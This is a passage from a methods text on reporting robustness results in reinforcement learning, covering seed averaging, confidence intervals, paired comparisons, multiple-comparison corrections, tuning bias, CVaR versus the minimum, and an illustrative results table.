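The order of averaging and taking the minimum also matters when results are combined across training seeds. In their tables, Tanabe and colleagues find each policy's minimum and then average the ten minima. In their plots, they average the ten policies' returns at each parameter value and mark the lowest point of the resulting curve. The plotted minimum can't be lower than the figure in the tables, and it can be much higher. Suppose each of ten policies returns 0 in a different one of ten contexts and 100 in the other nine. The mean of the minima is 0, but the average return is 90 in every context, so the lowest point of the curve is 90. The mean of the minima is usually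 the relevant figure, because a robot runs only one policy.

Returns need a common scale before they can be averaged over tasks, because a pendulum and a half-cheetah have different reward scales. Zouitine and colleagues divide each method's gain over the ordinary policy by M2TD3's gain, which magnifies noise wherever M2TD3 gained little. In the task where a humanoid stands up, M2TD3's worst-case score on this scale is 1.0 ± 3.32 and domain randomisation's is 0.04 ± 4.1. One such task can dominate the spread of an average over five, so a paper should also give each task's results in their original units.

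### What a ± covers

Reinforcement learning researchers were slow to measure how much luck in training affects their results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two papers that helped change this. Henderson and colleagues (2018) varied only the random seed and got learning curves that did not overlap. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that comparing averages of five runs on a set of Atari games gave false positives more than half the time. One should expect a rate of about half if nobody calculates an interval, since one of two equally good methods nearly always has the higher average.

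Agarwal and colleagues recommended bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the results, and the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of runs before averaging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) follows this advice. With nine seeds, it drops the two best and two worst results and averages the other five.

The interquartile mean describes a typical training run well, but it is a poor choice for robustness tests. If two of ten policies have a sampled minimum return of 0 and the other eight have 80, the ordinary mean is 64, but the interquartile mean is 80 and hides the two failures. The interquartile mean over 50 contexts would discard the 12 worst.

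The ± sign also has several meanings. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) points out that the standard deviation measures how much training runs differ, while a confidence interval measures how uncertain their mean is. If the returns of ten policies have a standard deviation of 100, a paper could correctly report ±100 (standard deviation), ±32 (standard error) or ±72 (95 per cent interval). The last figure uses a multiplier of 2.26 from the t-distribution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends. The microrobot paper uses 1.96, which is accurate for large samples but would give only ±62 with ten policies.

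Even a correct interval may leave out part of the uncertainty. If S policies all face the same J sets of K contexts, the variance of the overall sampled mean is roughly

v₁/S + v₂/J + v₃/(JK)

where v₁ is the variance between policies, v₂ between sets and v₃ between contexts within a set. Suppose the standard deviations are 100, 200 and 300, and the test uses ten policies, 20 sets and 50 contexts per set. The three terms are then 1,000, 2,000 and 90, giving a standard error of 56. A standard error calculated from the ten policies' results would be about 32, because all ten faced the same sets. It is the right figure for a claim about those 20 sets, but too small for a claim about new sets of the same kind. Drawing more contexts from each set would barely improve the mean, although it would still help to find bad cases.

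### Comparing methods on the same contexts

A tester can remove much of the noise from a comparison by running both policies in the same contexts and analysing the difference in return in each one. Suppose the returns of two policies both have a standard deviation of 20 across contexts, with a correlation of 0.8 because heavy robots are hard for both. The difference between their mean returns has a standard error of 4.0 with 50 separate contexts for each policy, and 1.8 with 50 shared contexts. Reaching 1.8 with separate contexts would take 250 per policy.

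Methods can share training seeds too. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains each variant with the same 50 seeds, subtracts the results seed by seed, and resamples the 50 differences to get an interval. Pairing results by seed reduces noise only if a given seed tends to help both methods or hurt both. Two very different algorithms may soon use the random numbers in unrelated ways, so sharing seeds would help little.

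If every policy faces the same sets, the tester can calculate an interval for the difference between two methods as follows:

1. For each policy and each set, calculate the sampled minimum and the sampled mean.
2. Draw as many training seeds as there are, with replacement, so that some occur twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for both methods if they share seeds, and separate draws otherwise.
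3. Draw the sets with replacement in the same way, always using the same draw for both methods.
4. Average the minima and the means over the drawn seeds and sets, and subtract one method's averages from the other's.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the differences form the interval.

This procedure doesn't resample the contexts within a set. Resampling them would be reasonable for the mean but not for the minimum, because a resample can never include a return lower than the lowest one observed, and about 36 per cent of resamples of 50 contexts would omit that one. The interval therefore describes the minimum of K contexts, not the true worst case.

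Resampling works poorly with very few seeds. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which trains language-model agents, resamples three seeds and then the test items within each. All three draws land on the seed with the lowest result one time in 27, or 3.7 per cent of the time, which is more than the 2.5 per cent that a 95 per cent interval cuts off at each end. If we ignore the variation between test items, the interval for the difference between two methods therefore runs from the lowest of the three seeds' differences to the highest. It excludes zero whenever all three differences have the same sign, which would happen a quarter of the time even if the methods were equally good.

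The paper acknowledges that its intervals are approximate. It gives more weight to its method being ahead in all nine combinations of seed and environment. If the two methods were equally good and the nine results independent, there would be a 1 in 512 chance of this happening.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured the benefit of extra seeds by training every method 20 times on eight tasks. The 95 per cent interval was about ±90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. Adding more than five seeds narrowed it only a little further. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

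A few seeds also give only a rough estimate of how often training fails. The paper on automata learning gives intervals for the chance that a new training run succeeds. If all 50 runs succeed, the interval is 92.9 to 100 per cent. With ten runs, all successful, the same formula gives 72 to 100 per cent.

### Comparing two finished policies

An engineer choosing between two finished policies needs to compare only those policies, not the average performance of their training methods. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) addresses this simpler problem for robots, where each trial on real hardware is expensive. It presents STEP, a test of whether a new policy succeeds more often than a baseline. The engineer checks the results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough, so an easy comparison takes fewer trials than a close one. STEP limits the chance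 of wrongly declaring the new policy better. An ordinary significance test loses that protection if the engineer checks it after every trial and stops at the first significant result.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the problem to scores between 0 and 1, such as partial progress on a task. It compares mean scores without assuming a particular distribution shape. A tester could use such a method for the average return by drawing a new context for each trial and rescaling the returns to between 0 and 1. The rescaling requires knowing the lowest and highest possible return.

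Neither test compares minima. To compare bad cases, the tester could set a minimum acceptable return, count each rollout that reaches it as a success and the rest as failures, and use STEP to compare the success rates. This shows which policy fails less often but not how badly each one fails.

### Bold type and tuned settings

Many tables print the best result in bold, which readers may take as a sign that the difference is real. Xie and colleagues use a one-standard-error rule for bold type, but meeting it is only weak evidence of a real difference. If the rule requires the gap to exceed one method's standard error, two equally good methods with equal standard errors would meet it almost half the time. If it requires that their error bars not overlap, they would meet it about 17 per cent of the time. An interval for the difference shows how strong the evidence is without a cut-off for bold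 type.

Xie and colleagues make 48 comparisons between SIRSA and its rivals, covering six rivals, four tasks and two measures. If all the methods were equally good, two or three comparisons would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction) or controlling the share of false discoveries. Dividing the level by 48 raises the threshold from 2.1 to about 3.9 combined standard errors. SIRSA's lead over Ensemble in peg insertion is well above the new threshold, but its lead over Set-EPOpt is below it.

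As with SIRSA's α, choosing a method's settings by their test scores makes results look better than they are, and the effect grows with the number of settings tried. The best of 16 equally good settings scores about 1.8 standard errors too high on average. The tester can avoid this by choosing settings on one group of uncertainty sets and reporting results on another.

Testing on new contexts is not enough to support a claim about a training method, because the winning setting may have benefited from lucky training runs. The tester should also train new policies with that setting and report only their results. A claim about one finished policy requires new contexts but no retraining.

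All methods should get the same amount of tuning. In one *CRAX* task, lowering one training setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised three methods' rewards from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake a rival. Tuning only the rival would have wrongly ranked it ahead of them.

The paper should also name the measure used to choose the setting. EPOpt showed in peg insertion that the setting with the best minimum can have a much lower mean than another setting.

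### Between the minimum and the mean

Instead of relying on one extreme return, a tester can report a quantile or the conditional value-at-risk. Sort the K returns from lowest to highest, call them r₁ to r_K, and let m be αK, rounded down. Then

α-quantile = r_m

CVaR = (r₁ + … + r_m) / m

With K = 50 and α = 0.1, m is 5. Suppose the five lowest returns are 12, 38, 41, 45 and 49. The minimum is 12, the quantile is 49 and the CVaR is 185/5 = 37. If the lowest return were 2 instead of 12, the minimum would fall by 10 and the CVaR by 2. The quantile would stay the same, because it marks where the worst tenth ends and doesn't measure how bad the returns below it are.

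The next table shows how the three measures behave when returns are normally distributed and K = 50. All figures are in standard deviations of the returns.

| Measure | Average distance below the mean | Variation between repeated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2.25 | 0.46 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1.71 | 0.27 |
| Quantile, α = 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.24 |

The CVaR has about a third of the minimum's variance and depends much less on the number of contexts. Going from 50 contexts to 200 lowers the expected minimum by 0.5 standard deviations, but the expected CVaR by only 0.03. Readers can therefore compare CVaRs fairly well between papers that use different numbers of contexts, provided the papers use the same α and similar sets of contexts.

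Dong and colleagues give another reason to average over several bad cases. A set of disturbances may include some that could never happen, such as physically impossible parameters for a helicopter. A policy trained for the single worst case may then perform worse under realistic conditions in order to cope with an impossible one. Their algorithm instead trains on the average over the k worst opponents. The same concern applies to a test, since the sampled minimum may come from an impossible context. But if the tester knows which contexts are impossible, it is better to remove them from the set than to include them in an average.

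The main argument for reporting the minimum is that CVaR, which averages the lowest returns, can make a catastrophic failure look like mediocre performance. Lowest returns of 0, 60, 60, 60 and 60 have a mean of 48, and so do 45, 47, 48, 49 and 51. If a return of 0 means a wrecked robot, an engineer needs to know about that failure. In the earlier example, policies A and B both have a CVaR of 80 at α = 0.1, although A fails completely in 2 per cent of the set and B never does.

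The earlier volume guarantee is also stronger for the minimum. It allows up to 5.8 per cent of the set to do worse than the lowest of 50 returns, but up to 17.4 per cent to do worse than the fifth-lowest. The minimum doesn't require a choice of α, but a paper that reports a CVaR should fix α before the test, because a different α can change the ranking.

The minimum, the CVaR and the mean can all be computed from the same rollouts, so reporting all three requires no extra runs. A plot of all the returns gives more detail than these three numbers. Dong and colleagues plot the distribution of each method's returns over many combinations of mass and friction, which lets the reader see whether a low average comes from a few very low returns or from slightly lower returns everywhere.

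### A model results table

The figures below are invented. Two methods, P and Q, each produced ten policies. All 20 policies ran on the same 20 sets of 50 contexts, with one rollout per context. Returns can range from 0 to 100. Before the test, the designer chose 40 as the lowest acceptable return.

| Measure | P | Q | P minus Q (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled mean | 82 | 88 | −6 (−8 to −4) |
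| CVaR in each set, α = 0.1 | 70 | 57 | 13 (7 to 19) |
| Sampled minimum in each set | 64 | 36 | 28 (18 to 38) |
| Share of rollouts below 40 | 0.1% | 2.0% | −1.9 points (−2.8 to −1.0) |
| Lowest of all 10,000 returns | 31 | 0 | not calculated |

The first four rows are averages over the 20 sets and ten policies, with intervals from resampling both. The last row has no interval because resampling can't produce a return lower than those observed. Q has a higher average return than P, but its returns fall below 40 in about one rollout in 50, compared with one in 1,000 for P.

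If the designer also searched for bad contexts, the result belongs in a separate table with the number of rollouts the search used. The paper should also disclose:

- the centre, width and shape of each test set, and the range of the training contexts
- K, how the tester drew the contexts, and the number of rollouts in each
- the number of training seeds, and whether the methods shared seeds, sets and contexts
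- the order in which the tester took minima and means over rollouts, contexts, sets and seeds
- what each ± or interval means, and whether it covers variation between seeds, sets or both
- how the designer chose α and the training settings, and on which contexts
- the individual returns, in a file that others can download.
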